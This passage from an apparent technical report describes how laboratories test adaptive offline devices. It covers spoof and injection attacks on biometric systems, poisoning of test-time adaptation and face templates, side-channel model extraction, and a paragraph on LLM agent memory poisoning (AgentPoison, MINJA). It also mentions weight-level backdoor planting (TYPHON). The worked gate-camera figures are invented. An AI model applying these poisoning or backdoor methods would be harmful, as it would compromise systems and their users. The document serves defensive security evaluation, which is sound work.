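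ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023) also recommends testing fakes in rounds to find out which ones are effective, much as testers at the gate would revise their panels. A related standard, ISO/IEC 19989-3 (2020), fits spoof testing into Common Criteria and gives the developer and the evaluator separate duties.

### What FIDO and Android accept

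In a FIDO Alliance test, the laboratory enrols 15 people and picks 14 species, or types of fake. Six are Level A attacks (for example, a photograph from social media), which a layman can prepare in less than a day with standard equipment. The other eight are Level B attacks (for example, a paper mask or a video of the victim), which take a proficient person up to a week to prepare. The laboratory makes one fake of each species for each person, 210 in all, and presents each one ten times.

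| Scheme | Tries | Highest success rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO Alliance, sign-in devices, levels 1 and 1+ | 150 per species | 15% per species (22 of 150) |
| FIDO Alliance, sign-in devices, levels 2 and 2+ | 150 per species | 7% per species (10 of 150) |
| FIDO Alliance, remote face checks | 150 per species, 2,100 in all | 7% per species and 4% overall (84 of 2,100) |
| Android, Class 3, the strongest class | Set by the test method | 7% |

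Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reported that specialists wanted Android's limit to be closer to 1 per cent for a class that Google calls strong. At least one laboratory, iBeta, has applied a 1 per cent limit. According to its *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), iBeta's Level 2 test of a spoof detector uses five species of fake, with up to $300 of materials for each, and allows fakes to succeed in 1 per cent of 750 presentations. Two products can therefore both advertise that they passed a spoof test even though the limit for one was seven times stricter than for the other.

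A 7 per cent limit on the success rate of an attack gives less protection if the attacker can try again. With five independent tries at 7 per cent each, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.93^5$, or about 30 per cent. With fifty tries it is about 97 per cent. Phones lock after a few failures, and the FIDO Alliance requires products to limit attempts, though laboratories turn that limit off while they test. At an unattended gate with no limit on attempts, an intruder would very likely get in on the first evening.

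The average within a species can also hide a person whom the product doesn't protect. Ten successes in 150 tries might be spread evenly, or they might all come from one victim's mask, which worked ten times out of ten, and the product passes either way. At the quarry, the equivalent would be one listed vehicle that anybody could imitate, which is all an intruder would need. The laboratory should report the worst result for a single reference alongside the average.

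The counts also leave some statistical doubt. The FIDO Alliance applies its accuracy limits to the upper end of a confidence interval, but its spoofing limits to the observed count. If the 150 tries were independent, 10 successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Because the tries involve only 15 people, they are not fully independent, and the real uncertainty is larger.

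The assumed strength of the attacker matters more than any of these details. Under the general Common Criteria table, a Level B attack that needs a week (1 point), a proficient attacker (3), public knowledge (0), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4) would score 9, the top of the Basic range. The comparison is rough, because the FIDO Alliance derives its levels from a different table with an extra factor for obtaining the victim's face or fingerprint, but it suggests that a product could pass the FIDO test and remain vulnerable to the Enhanced-Basic attackers that an AVA_VAN.3 product must withstand. The FIDO test leaves out Level C attacks, which use silicone masks and expert labour.

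The laboratory tailors four of the eight Level B species to the product's technology, so the test includes some defence-aware attacks. But it must also send the vendor its recipes and materials well before testing starts. This makes the results fairer and easier to reproduce, but it lets the vendor train the detector on the same fakes that the test will use. A certification body for the gate camera could publish a common set of attacks and withhold the tailored ones until the test is over.

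The FIDO procedure also doesn't test whether someone could poison an adaptive product's stored face template over time, because the laboratory switches off reference updates for its accuracy tests.

### Testing injected video

In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds a recording or a generated video into the system as if it had come from the camera. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the capture device, so it excludes injection attacks. Persona (2026), a company that sells identity checks, points out that genuine footage of a victim can pass every analysis of the image, so a detector has to find signs of tampering in how the data arrived.

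CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN, 2024), is the first standard for testing defences against attacks that replace or modify a biometric sample before the system extracts features from it. It is provisional and was initially valid for three years. The tester needs material to inject, such as a deepfake of the victim, and a way to inject it, such as a program that poses as a webcam or software that imitates a whole phone. A detector may catch one combination and miss another, so the tester has to vary both. As in spoof testing, the laboratory also measures how often the product rejects genuine users.

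The British company iProov has had its face-verification product tested against injection attacks. Biometric Update's *iProov becomes first vendor to achieve Ingenium Level 4* reports a result of High under CEN/TS 18099 and Level 4 on the scale of the testing laboratory, Ingenium. The product rejected 1.3 per cent of genuine users, and the standard allows up to 15 per cent, according to iProov (2026). In *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness*, iProov says that the product blocked every injection attempt during 40 days of testing.

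That last claim comes from the vendor, and 40 days is a better measure of the laboratory's effort than of the product's strength. To put an upper limit on the attacks' success rates, a buyer would have to ask how many independent attempts the laboratory made with each kind of attack. By the rule of three, if one attack failed in all 300 attempts, its success rate is below about 1 per cent, but that limit doesn't apply to attacks the laboratory didn't try. The result also covers only injection, so resistance to masks needs a separate test.

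The level matters when comparing certificates. Biometric Update's *Unissey levels-up biometric injection attack detection certification* reports that another face-recognition company reached the lower "substantial" level, and that a European rule for providers of trusted identity services was on track to require the high level. An international standard, ISO 25456, is also in development. According to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, it is expected to weight attacks by their complexity, which would bring it closer to Common Criteria's attack scores.

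Some schemes check these defences only on paper. For remote face checks, the FIDO Alliance requires the vendor to document its protection against injection and the laboratory to verify the documentation, though it says later versions may add penetration tests. A certification body should not accept a documentation check alone for the gate camera. An intruder could unplug the imaging sensor and play a recording of the listed white pickup into the cable, and tests with panels would not reveal this weakness. The FIDO Alliance mentions a defence that also works offline: shining coloured light on the face in a random order and checking that the video shows it. Similarly, the gate camera could flash its own lamp unpredictably and reject a vehicle whose image did not brighten at the right moments. Testers would then have to try an attack that brightens the recording in time with the lamp.

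### DARPA's SABER programme

Biometric tests take place indoors, with one sensor and attacks from a catalogue. SABER is an attempt by the US defence research agency DARPA to test AI the way an enemy would attack it. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* explains the motive. Researchers had shown that printed patches, poisoned data and model theft can work, but usually under "relatively pristine control", and nobody had demonstrated them in operational settings. DARPA concluded that the risks to AI systems on a battlefield were largely unknown.

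DARPA's SABER programme is building a red team to assess autonomous ground vehicles and drones. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* reports that DARPA wanted systems that could be in service within one to three years. Most public information about the method comes from DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), written for companies that wanted to take part. Contractors invent the attacks, another contractor combines them into a toolkit, and a government team carries them out on the test range.

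The targets are small models that recognise and classify things, and language models are out of scope. The red team may attack them by any route, such as placing a printed patch in the vehicle's path, corrupting the data that engineers use for retraining, or breaking into the software that runs the model. DARPA counts an attack only if it affects the AI, so jamming the operators' command links would not qualify. The vehicles carry several kinds of sensor, and the team has to consider how an attack affects all of them. A patch that fools a colour camera may do nothing to a laser scanner. The imagined gate camera has only one sensor, which makes the intruder's task easier.

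DARPA plans to vary what the red team knows, using white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" conditions. In the last of these, the team presumably cannot query the system at all. An evaluator of an offline product could borrow this design. If attacks on the gate camera succeeded in 60 per cent of tries when the testers had the model, but in only 3 per cent when they could only watch the barrier, the camera's security would depend almost entirely on nobody copying the model. The certification body would then need strong evidence that nobody could copy it.

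Each exercise lasts at least seven days. The red team can learn from what it sees, but it gets no live updates from the team that operates the vehicles. DARPA measures success by how far an attack degrades the system and the decisions of the person supervising it. It sets no advance limit on computing power, but counts the amount used when it rates the red team's effectiveness. The programme also plans to examine how stealthy the attacks are. An attack that works but alerts the supervisor is less useful to an attacker than one that nobody notices, although the difference would be small at an unattended quarry.

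The public documents describe only plans. The answers date from March 2025, before the programme had results, and state that participants need DARPA's approval before publishing anything. The exercises also require a SECRET clearance, so a lack of published results would not show that the vehicles had resisted attack well. A certification body cannot yet cite SABER as evidence about any kind of product, but the programme's design is still worth copying.

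### What each kind of test misses

A standard laboratory test measures known attacks well, but it tests each one separately. A laboratory might find that a panel fails at noon and that a floodlight only dazzles the camera, without trying the two together. It is also likely to miss attacks newer than its catalogue, skilled attackers whom the scheme excludes, and any site feature it didn't reproduce, such as a bend in the road that lets a driver approach from the camera's weakest angle.

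A red team is more likely to find such things, but it measures them badly. If the testers at the quarry managed six tries an hour for ten hours a day, a seven-day exercise would give them 420 tries, or 30 for each of 14 attacks. If one attack failed all 30 times, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 10 per cent on its success rate, compared with 2 per cent after 150 failed tries in a FIDO test. A red team also tends to pursue the first thing that works. It may spend the whole week on one weakness and miss four others, and a different team might have found a different one. Its results are therefore a poor basis for ranking two products.

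For the gate camera, the laboratory should run the standard tests first, because they take little effort and will catch the obvious failures. The red team can then work at a realistic site on attacks that need imagination. If it finds one that works, the laboratory should repeat that attack often enough to measure its success rate and score its attack potential. The laboratory should also keep the panels, recordings and code, since the testers will need to repeat the attacks once the camera is allowed to adapt.

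## Testing attacks on the adaptation process

After measuring a baseline for one fixed state, the testers switch adaptation back on and check whether an attacker can use early inputs to make a later attack succeed. Much of the published work on such attacks concerns models that serve many users at once, so an evaluator of an offline device has to work out which results still apply when the attacker controls only the input to one sensor.

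### How a model adapts to its inputs

In each cycle of test-time adaptation, the device receives an image or a batch of images and computes a quantity from them without needing correct answers. It uses the result to change part of the model, and it keeps the changed model for the next input. The update rule $U$ in $s_t=U(s_{t-1},x_t)$ represents this cycle.

Many methods change the network's normalisation layers. Such a layer takes an activation $z$, one of the network's internal signals, and rescales it:

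$$z'=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the activation's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift. A frozen network uses $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from its training images. At a dusty site the activations have a different mean and spread, so the next layers receive values unlike those in training. Re-estimating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from current images brings the values back into the usual range.

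Entropy minimisation also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$. It suits networks that give each possible answer $j$ a probability $p_j$, and it uses the entropy of those probabilities as a measure of how unsure the network is:

$$H(p)=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

TENT, a common baseline, adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly after each batch to lower the average entropy of the network's predictions. With two possible answers, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.67, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. Because TENT has no labels, it makes the network more confident in whichever answer the network already favours. This tends to help while most of those answers are right, but an attacker can do damage by supplying images on which they are wrong or nearly random.

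An attacker can try to exploit the hypothetical gate camera's normalisation statistics and stored references, but the camera has no class probabilities to sharpen.

### Ten poisoned images in a batch of 200

Suppose that a network re-estimates its statistics from each batch of 200 images. For one activation, the 190 benign images have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An attacker supplies the other ten, and in each of them the activation is 8. The new statistics are:

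$$\mu=\frac{10\times 8}{200}=0.4,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{190\times 1+10\times 64}{200}-0.4^2=3.99,\qquad \sigma\approx 2$$

An activation of 1 from an image the attacker did not modify becomes $(1-0.4)/2=0.3$, whereas it would have stayed at 1 without the attacker.

The larger standard deviation also brings the activations of benign images closer together. Two vehicles with activations of 1 and −1 were 2 apart before the poisoning and are 1 apart after it. If the later layers preserve this effect, the camera will produce more similar outputs for different vehicles, and an unchanged match threshold will accept more false matches. Real networks have thousands of activations, and no attacker can set each one at will, so only testing can show how large the effect is in practice.

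### Poisoning one image at a time

A camera at a gate sees one vehicle at a time, and some methods adapt to single images. In dynamic unsupervised adaptation (DUA), the network makes several altered copies of each new image, takes their statistics and blends these into the stored ones. Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, attacked DUA with settings that give this update for the mean:

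$$\hat\mu_t=(1-w_t)\,\hat\mu_{t-1}+w_t\,\mu_t,\qquad w_t=0.1\times 0.94^{\,t}+0.005$$

The weight $w_t$ of a new image starts near 0.1 and settles close to 0.005 after about a hundred images, so an attacker has more influence soon after installation. If the first ten images after installation all have an activation of 8, the stored mean moves from 0 to about 4.4. Once the weight has settled, the same ten images move it to only about 0.4.

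An intruder who comes on the first day has roughly eleven times as much influence as one who comes a month later. If the camera restarts the schedule after a power cut, an intruder can regain that advantage by cutting the power, so testers should also try the attack after a restart.

The low weight also slows recovery. At a weight of 0.005, it takes 138 images of ordinary traffic to remove half of a shift in the mean, which is more than two days at a quarry with 60 vehicles a day.

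### What attackers have achieved against shared models

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who is something like a malicious insider, knows the model's current weights and can see the other images in the batch. The attacker wants the model to give a specific wrong label to one image that the attacker has not altered. The researchers tested this attack on standard sets of photographs with added blur, noise and simulated weather, in batches of 200.

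On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, attacks with ten malicious images succeeded in at least 92.8 per cent of trials against each of six adaptation methods. On CIFAR-10-C, which has tiny pictures in ten categories, attacks with ten images succeeded in only 23 to 26 per cent of trials, and the attacker needed 40 images to pass 80 per cent. Because success rates vary this much between datasets, a laboratory cannot apply a published rate to a product.

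Those malicious images could have any pixel values, but Wu and colleagues also disguised some as snowfall and mixed them with photographs of snowy scenes. Attacks using twenty disguised images still succeeded in 64 to 68 per cent of trials against the three methods tested. At a quarry, an intruder could similarly disguise an attack as dust, if they found a way to reproduce the pattern in front of the lens.

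The attacker in Cong and colleagues' experiments has much less information. This attacker knows which adaptation method the model uses and can collect images similar to its training data, but never sees the model's weights or even its answers, and cannot choose when the poisoned images arrive. The aim is to make the model worse for everyone. The researchers poisoned four methods:

| Method | What it changes | Images per update | Poisoned images |
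|---|---|---|---|
| TTT (test-time training) | Most of the network's weights, by practising on a side task: guessing how far an image has been rotated | 1 | Altered to make the rotation hard to guess |
| DUA | Normalisation statistics | 1 | Ordinary images with random noise added |
| TENT | Normalisation statistics, scale and shift | 200 | Altered to make a substitute model unsure |
| RPL (robust pseudo-labelling) | The same as TENT, with a formula less sensitive to wrong guesses | 200 | The same images as for TENT |

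Ten noisy images reduced the accuracy on clean images of one network using DUA from 76.20 to 41.83 per cent. This matters for offline devices because DUA adapts to one image at a time and the attacker did not need a model to make the noise.

The order of the images mattered as much as their number. Cong and colleagues gave another network 500 benign and 500 poisoned images, then tested it on blurred pictures. A frozen copy scored 58.10 per cent on those pictures. Adaptation still helped when the benign images came last, raising the score to 66.17 per cent, but it lowered the score to 44.43 per cent when the poisoned images came last.

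Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier experiments exaggerated the danger. They say an outsider would not normally know the current weights of a model that keeps changing or see other users' images, and one user could not inject all the poison before adaptation begins. They gave their attacker the model's initial weights and its answers to the attacker's own images, and mixed the poisoned images into the stream as the model adapted.

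Under these rules, ROID and CoTTA, two of the more cautious adaptation methods, lost little accuracy. ROID's error on CIFAR-10-C was 16.4 per cent without an attack, and none of the seven attacks that were spread evenly through the stream raised it above 19.2 per cent. CoTTA did about as well. Both methods keep a slow-moving average of the model's weights, so no single batch can change it much. Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation is more robust than researchers had believed.

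However, that conclusion does not hold for every method. The paper's new attack raised TENT's error from 19.72 to 73.86 per cent, far above the 43.81 per cent error of a frozen copy of the model. Because the result depends so heavily on the update rule, a maker who cites research on "robust adaptation" should have to show that the research used the same rule as the product.

### Attacks that leave most outputs looking normal

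A general loss of accuracy is likely to attract attention. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack meant to cause errors only on images that carry a chosen trigger, such as faint stripes or a patch in each corner. The effect resembles a backdoor, but the attacker never alters the training data or the delivered model.

The attacker has a copy of the initial model and some images, but doesn't know the update rule or what other users will submit. The researchers therefore repeatedly shuffled the attacker's own images into simulated batches, in which some images served as triggered victims, some as poison, and the rest as benign traffic. They adjusted the poison until it worked across many of these batches. They optimised mainly for attack success and gave less weight to keeping the benign predictions unchanged, because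 the two aims almost always conflicted.

On CIFAR-10-C, the striped trigger produced the attacker's chosen label in 90 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the adaptation method, compared with about 3 per cent without an attack. The overall mix of labels stayed close to normal.

In that main experiment the attacker supplied half of all images. When the share varied randomly between 10 and 50 per cent, the average success rate fell to about 60 per cent, and when the share was near 10 per cent in most batches, it fell to about 38 per cent. The poisoned and triggered images also had to be in the same batch, so the experiments don't show that a trigger would keep working after the attacker had left.

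The researchers in this study also judged what was "normal" only by comparing statistics that an operator could compute without knowing the right answers, such as how often the model gives each label and how sure it is. A laboratory knows the right answers, so it should measure accuracy on ordinary inputs directly.

### Defences that the testers should attack

Blending the new statistics with those from training is one way to reduce an attacker's influence. In the worked example, giving the training statistics a weight of 0.6 would turn the benign activation of 1 into about 0.57 instead of 0.3. Wu and colleagues found that, in models trained to resist altered images, this blend cut the success rate of an attack with 20 malicious images to about 20 per cent on ImageNet-C, but more malicious images could raise it again.

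Su and colleagues added defences to entropy minimisation one at a time. With no defence, their strongest attack on the method produced an error of 73.86 per cent. The error fell to 35.86 per cent when the model ignored images for which its predictions were uncertain, and to 20.05 per cent when it also had to give consistent predictions on altered copies of each image.

An attacker who knows about a filter can evade it. Nguyen and Nguyen's poisoned images made the model more confident than benign ones did, so a filter that rejects uncertain images would let them through. Using a slow-moving average of the model's weights cut the attack's success rate to about 13 per cent, but Nguyen and Nguyen brought it back up to about 41 per cent by blurring, cropping and flipping the poisoned images.

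They also tested a defence that replaces each mean with a median. Their attack still succeeded in 72 to 84 per cent of cases, although the defence looks promising in the worked example. There, ten extreme values would move the median to only about 0.07 if the benign values follow a bell curve. The testers should therefore redesign the attack for each adaptation defence too.

### What carries over to a single offline device

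All four studies fed digital images to models in a laboratory, and none used a camera that adapted at a real site. Their results show that poisoned inputs can steer common update rules. They don't give a success rate for the gate camera, because the intruder isn't in the same position as a user of a shared service.

An offline camera may not process images in batches, but may calculate its statistics from a store of recent images. If the store holds the last 200, ten visits by the intruder have the same effect as ten poisoned images in a batch, and the next vehicle to arrive is the victim. Wu and colleagues left out methods that adapt to single images because those methods judge each image independently, but this is true only if the device discards its changes after each image. DUA keeps them, so an earlier visit can affect a later one.

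The attacker's share of the inputs can be higher at a quiet gate than on a busy service. Su and colleagues reasonably assume that one user cannot monopolise a shared model. At a quarry with 60 vehicles a day, three extra visits would give the intruder about 5 per cent of the day's images. At night, when nobody else comes, the intruder could supply every image for hours. Testers should therefore calculate the share over the period of inputs that the update rule uses, which may be much shorter than a day.

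The intruder has much less control over each image. Nguyen and Nguyen allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255 in every pixel, but distortion from the weather and the lens would remove most of that detail from a printed panel. The intruder could still shine a floodlight at the camera or hang a speckled sheet in front of it. These are crude ways to distort normalisation statistics, but random noise is also crude and worked well against DUA.

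The intruder can learn the initial weights by buying a unit and copying its model, and Su and colleagues assume their attacker knows these weights too. But their attacker also sees the model's full probabilities, while the intruder sees only whether the barrier rises. To make up for this, the intruder could film the quarry's traffic from the road for two weeks and play the film to the bought unit, which would give an approximate copy of the installed camera's state.

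The intruder also has a different goal from the attackers in these studies, who want to spoil the results for other people's images. The intruder wants the camera to accept the intruder's own lorry, and so controls the final image as well as the preparation. Controlling the final image could make the attack easier than expected from the published figures, but the intruder's weaker control over pixels could make it harder.

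### Poisoned face templates

The research closest to the gate camera concerns face recognition that updates its stored templates. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2020) describes an attacker who can only stand in front of the sensor. The attacker presents a series of faces that change step by step from the victim's to the attacker's own. The system accepts each one and adds it to the template, until it recognises the attacker as well as the victim. The attack worked in more than 70 per cent of cases with fewer than ten presentations when the attacker knew the network, and in about 15 per cent when the attacker had to use a substitute network.

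Suppose an intruder tries the same attack on the gate camera. The barrier opens if a vehicle is within 1.0 of a reference, and a match within 0.8 moves the reference a tenth of the way towards the new image. The intruder's lorry is 1.8 from the reference for the white pickup. On each visit, the intruder shows the camera something 0.8 from the current reference in the direction of the lorry, which moves the reference by 0.08. After ten visits the reference has moved 0.8, so the lorry is within 1.0 and the barrier opens.

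Visits by the real pickup pull the reference back. If the pickup comes once after every visit by the intruder, the reference approaches the required 0.8 but never reaches it. If the intruder comes twice for each visit by the pickup, the attack succeeds on the fourteenth visit. Vehicles that visit rarely are therefore the best targets, and a test that uses only the quarry's busiest vehicle would not reveal this. The camera keeps admitting the pickup throughout the attack, so the pickup's driver has nothing to report.

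A limit of 0.5 on the reference's total movement would stop this plan, because the lorry would still be 1.3 away. Lovisotto and colleagues proposed a different defence, which checks for updates that keep pointing in the same direction. This might raise false alarms at a quarry, because a pickup that gets browner with dust every day also changes in one direction.

### Poisoned agent memory

Language-model agents that save notes have a similar weakness, and an attacker can exploit it just by writing text. In 2024 Chen and colleagues presented AgentPoison, an attack that places a few false records in an agent's memory and uses trigger words chosen to make the agent retrieve them. The attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on average, with fewer than one record in a thousand poisoned.

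AgentPoison requires an attacker who can write to the agent's memory directly. MINJA, which Dong and colleagues described in 2025, works without that access. The attacker uses the agent like any other user and words requests so that the agent itself saves misleading records, which it later retrieves while working for someone else.

An assistant on an offline laptop may have only one user, but it still reads files that other people wrote. The testers could put a poisoned document among a month of ordinary ones, let the assistant work through them all, and then give it unrelated tasks in new sessions. They should also check whether deleting the document removes any notes the assistant made from it. If the notes remain, the owner may believe the problem is gone while the assistant continues to act on them.

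### A test protocol based on input streams

To test any of these systems, the laboratory needs a stream, which is a sequence of inputs in the order in which the device would receive them. A shuffled collection of images won't do, since Cong and colleagues' results changed by more than 20 points when the same numbers of benign and poisoned images arrived in a different order. The test can follow these steps:

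1. **Record benign streams.** The laboratory records ordinary traffic at several realistic sites for long enough to include changes in light, weather and dirt. It keeps some streams back, so that the testers cannot tailor their attack to the exact traffic it will meet.
2. **Choose the attacker's shares and times.** The testers insert attacker inputs at several shares, for example 1, 5, 20 and 50 per cent. They try them soon after installation, after a month of use, at night and after a restart, both spread out and close together.
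3. **Let the device adapt.** Each run starts from the same recorded state. The device processes the whole stream under its normal update rule, with every limit and filter switched on.
4. **Measure three things.** These are whether the attacker reaches the goal, how accurate the device is on ordinary inputs, and how well it recovers.
5. **Repeat with controls.** One control is the same adapting device with ordinary inputs in the attacker's places. The other is a frozen copy that receives the attacker's inputs.

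The ordinary inputs in the control run should match the attacker's in number and timing. Otherwise a difference between the runs might come from the extra traffic. The attacker then makes the same final attempt in every run. If $P_{\text{prep}}$ is the success rate after the attacker's preparation and $P_{\text{benign}}$ is the rate after the benign run, the value of the preparation is:

$$G=P_{\text{prep}}-P_{\text{benign}}$$

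Comparing the adapting camera with the frozen copy shows whether adaptation makes the camera easier to fool without any help from the intruder. It does if the lorry gets past the adapting camera more often than past the frozen one in benign runs. This could happen if the references spread out over time until they cover more kinds of vehicle.

An accuracy test can change the device, which may adapt to the test images as it would to any other input. Cong and colleagues used a fixed set of 1,000 test images and kept the measurements from altering the adapted model. A laboratory can prevent such changes by saving the device's state at each checkpoint and testing a copy.

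Testers measure recovery in two ways. They first let benign traffic continue and record how long the attack keeps working. In Cong and colleagues' experiments, 500 benign images largely repaired a model that used DUA, but collecting that many would take more than eight days at 60 vehicles a day. The testers then reset the device in each way the manual describes and check that the attack fails and that the state's hash matches the hash of the delivered state. A restart may clear the statistics in working memory but leave poisoned references in permanent storage.

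Testers should use a software copy of the device to search for a good attack. They can simulate many different weeks of traffic and adjust the attacker's inputs until the attack works in most of those weeks, as Nguyen and Nguyen did with batches. They then try the best attack plans on the held-back streams. Only a mathematical proof could rule out every plan of a stated kind.

### Why the whole run is the unit of measurement

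In a test of a frozen camera, each attempt can count as a separate trial as long as the conditions vary independently. On an adapting camera, the attempts within one run share a history, so the lorry may get in every time if poisoning has moved a reference far enough, and may fail every time if it hasn't.

Suppose the laboratory makes three runs of 100 attempts each, and the lorry never gets in. If all 300 attempts were independent, the 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate would be about 1 per cent. But attempts within a run share a history, so the laboratory has a sample of only three runs. The 95 per cent upper limit on the share of runs that end in success is therefore $1-0.05^{1/3}$, or about 63 per cent. The number of runs needed for a verdict depends on the success rate the certification body will tolerate.

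Judging each input separately would also hide the attack, because nothing goes wrong until the last visit. The laboratory should count a run as a success for the attacker if the lorry gets in on any of the allowed visits, and record which visit it was.

Each run needs to start again from the recorded state and use a different stretch of traffic. If the laboratory reuses one recorded week for every run, it learns only how the attack performs in that week.

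### The protocol at the gate camera

For the invented camera, a month of traffic at 60 vehicles a day is 1,800 images. If a test version of the camera can process one recorded image a second, a simulated month takes half an hour, and the laboratory can complete 100 runs in little more than two days. The testers give the intruder twenty visits over three weeks and one final attempt with the lorry. The results might look like this, with every figure invented:

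| Imagined condition | Runs in which the lorry got in | Listed vehicles refused |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy, with the intruder's visits | 4 of 100 | 6% |
| Adapting camera, with ordinary vehicles in place of the intruder's visits | 5 of 100 | 2% |
| Adapting camera, with the intruder's visits | 41 of 100 | 2% |
| The same, after one more week of ordinary traffic | 18 of 100 | 2% |
| The same, after a restart | 39 of 100 | 2% |
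| The same, after a factory reset | 4 of 100 | 6% |

In this imagined result, preparation raises the intruder's success rate from 5 to 41 per cent. An acceptance test would not detect this, because the camera refuses as few listed vehicles as in the benign run. Adaptation does help, since the frozen copy refuses three times as many listed vehicles. The restart hardly helps, which suggests that the damage is in the stored references and not in the statistics.

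The testers can check that explanation by switching on one kind of adaptation at a time. If the lorry gets in during 35 runs when only the references adapt, and during 6 when only the statistics do, the maker should start with the references. The maker might limit how far the references can move, or require staff to confirm updates for vehicles that seldom come. The testers would then attack the changed camera with a new plan.

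Finally, the testers should carry out the most successful plans at a real barrier, with printed panels and an ordinary unit. They can't repeat a three-week plan a hundred times, so the physical runs are mainly for checking the simulation. If the reference moves half as far at each real visit as in the simulation, the testers should correct the simulation and rerun it, with more visits for the intruder if the attack potential allows.

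## Testing what an attacker can do with the device in hand

The attacks described so far mostly reach the device through its sensor. Someone who buys, borrows or steals a unit can also open it, measure it, copy its storage and write to it.

An attacker who owns a unit can practise on it unseen. They can also copy the model, which gives them white-box rather than black-box access. And they can save the device's storage, try a poisoning plan, restore the saved copy and try another, much as the laboratory does.

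The laboratory needs at least three units for these tests: one to open and perhaps destroy, one to rehearse on, and one to leave intact as the target. If the testers attacked only the unit they had taken apart, they would not learn whether its secrets would help them attack another unit.

### Extracting the model

The testers start with the easiest attacks, which are reading the storage chip, trying the service port and reading the memory while the device runs. Encrypted storage protects only against the first. *Tessera* (Naskar, 2026) recovered every weight of three networks from the working memory of an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots and cameras. The attack required administrator rights but no software flaw, because the board's main processor and its AI accelerator share one memory. The networks were not encrypted, but a device that decrypts its weights into shared memory would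 expose them in the same way.

A stronger design keeps the key inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the ordinary operating system cannot read. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a design that also runs the model inside this environment. This can slow the device. *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such system for language models takes 5 to 28 per cent longer to produce the first word of an answer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that these environments were not built to withstand sustained attack by highly capable adversaries. A claim that a model is "protected" should therefore specify the kind of attacker it is protected against.

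An attacker can also train a substitute model on the device's answers without opening the device. Huang and colleagues report that researchers have done this with Android apps. A rate limit slows this attack. The laboratory should count how many answers a useful substitute needs, then check whether restarting the device or restoring its storage resets the limit.

Rate limits do nothing against an attacker who measures the chip. A processor's electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it handles. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) fed known inputs to two Jetson boards and recorded the emissions. For each weight, they calculated the emissions that every plausible value would cause and kept the value whose predicted emissions best matched the recording.

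On the older board, the researchers needed ten days to record the emissions and one or two more to align the recordings. They recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of a real image-recognition network, at about six minutes per weight. A million weights would take more than eleven years at that rate, although many computers could share the work. On the newer board they recovered only 316 parameters, all from the first layer. In later layers each measurement depends on four 8-bit weights, which raises the number of candidates from 256 to about 4.3 billion. The researchers judged that they couldn't extract the full network themselves but that a well-funded company or state could. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access, which the owner of an unattended device often can't do.

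The attack also requires knowing the network's architecture, but that is easier to find out. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) told 15 common architectures apart by their emissions. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 first-layer weights of a small network on the newer board. By combining several signals that depend on the same weight, they cut the recordings needed for one weight to about 10,000, from an average of 300,000 in the earlier attack.

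A laboratory can look for such leakage without extracting anything. It records the device's emissions while the device processes one fixed input and again while it processes random inputs, then compares the two sets:

$$t=\frac{\mu_f-\mu_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_f^2/N_f+\sigma_r^2/N_r}}$$

Here $\mu$, $\sigma^2$ and $N$ are the mean, variance and number of recordings in the fixed set ($f$) and the random set ($r$). By convention, $|t|$ above 4.5 means that the device leaks. Because $t$ grows with the square root of the number of recordings, a device that scores 3 after 100,000 recordings of each kind should score about 6 after 400,000. A pass therefore means little unless the laboratory states how many recordings it made.

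*No TPU Left Behind* uses this test to judge a defence for a Google accelerator chip. The developer trains several versions of each layer, and the device picks among them at random for every input. The defence brought the score below 4.5 for most of a network and changed accuracy by less than 1 per cent, but the model's size and running time grow in proportion to the number of versions.

### Altering the weights or the stored state

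To test whether the device detects tampering, the laboratory changes one stored item at a time and restarts the device. The items include the weights, the statistics, the references, the match threshold, the limits on adaptation and any counter of failed attempts. The device passes if it rejects the altered item and falls back to a safe state. If the device checks its storage only at startup, the laboratory also makes the changes while it is running.

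An attacker can tamper with a network without retraining it. Huang and colleagues describe TYPHON, an attack that calculates new values for selected weights and writes them into a phone app's model. It can plant a backdoor while leaving performance on ordinary inputs intact. On the hypothetical gate camera, an intruder could instead overwrite the white pickup's 512-byte reference with one computed from the intruder's own lorry.

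Secure boot is the usual defence. Each piece of startup software checks a digital signature on the next piece before running it, beginning with code that nobody can change. Testers have to find out where this chain ends, because it often covers the program but not the data. Some apps check their own models instead. Huang and colleagues report that one tool, MMGuard, verifies a model's hash at startup and adds about 0.45 seconds on average, but an attacker who can rewrite the app can remove the check.

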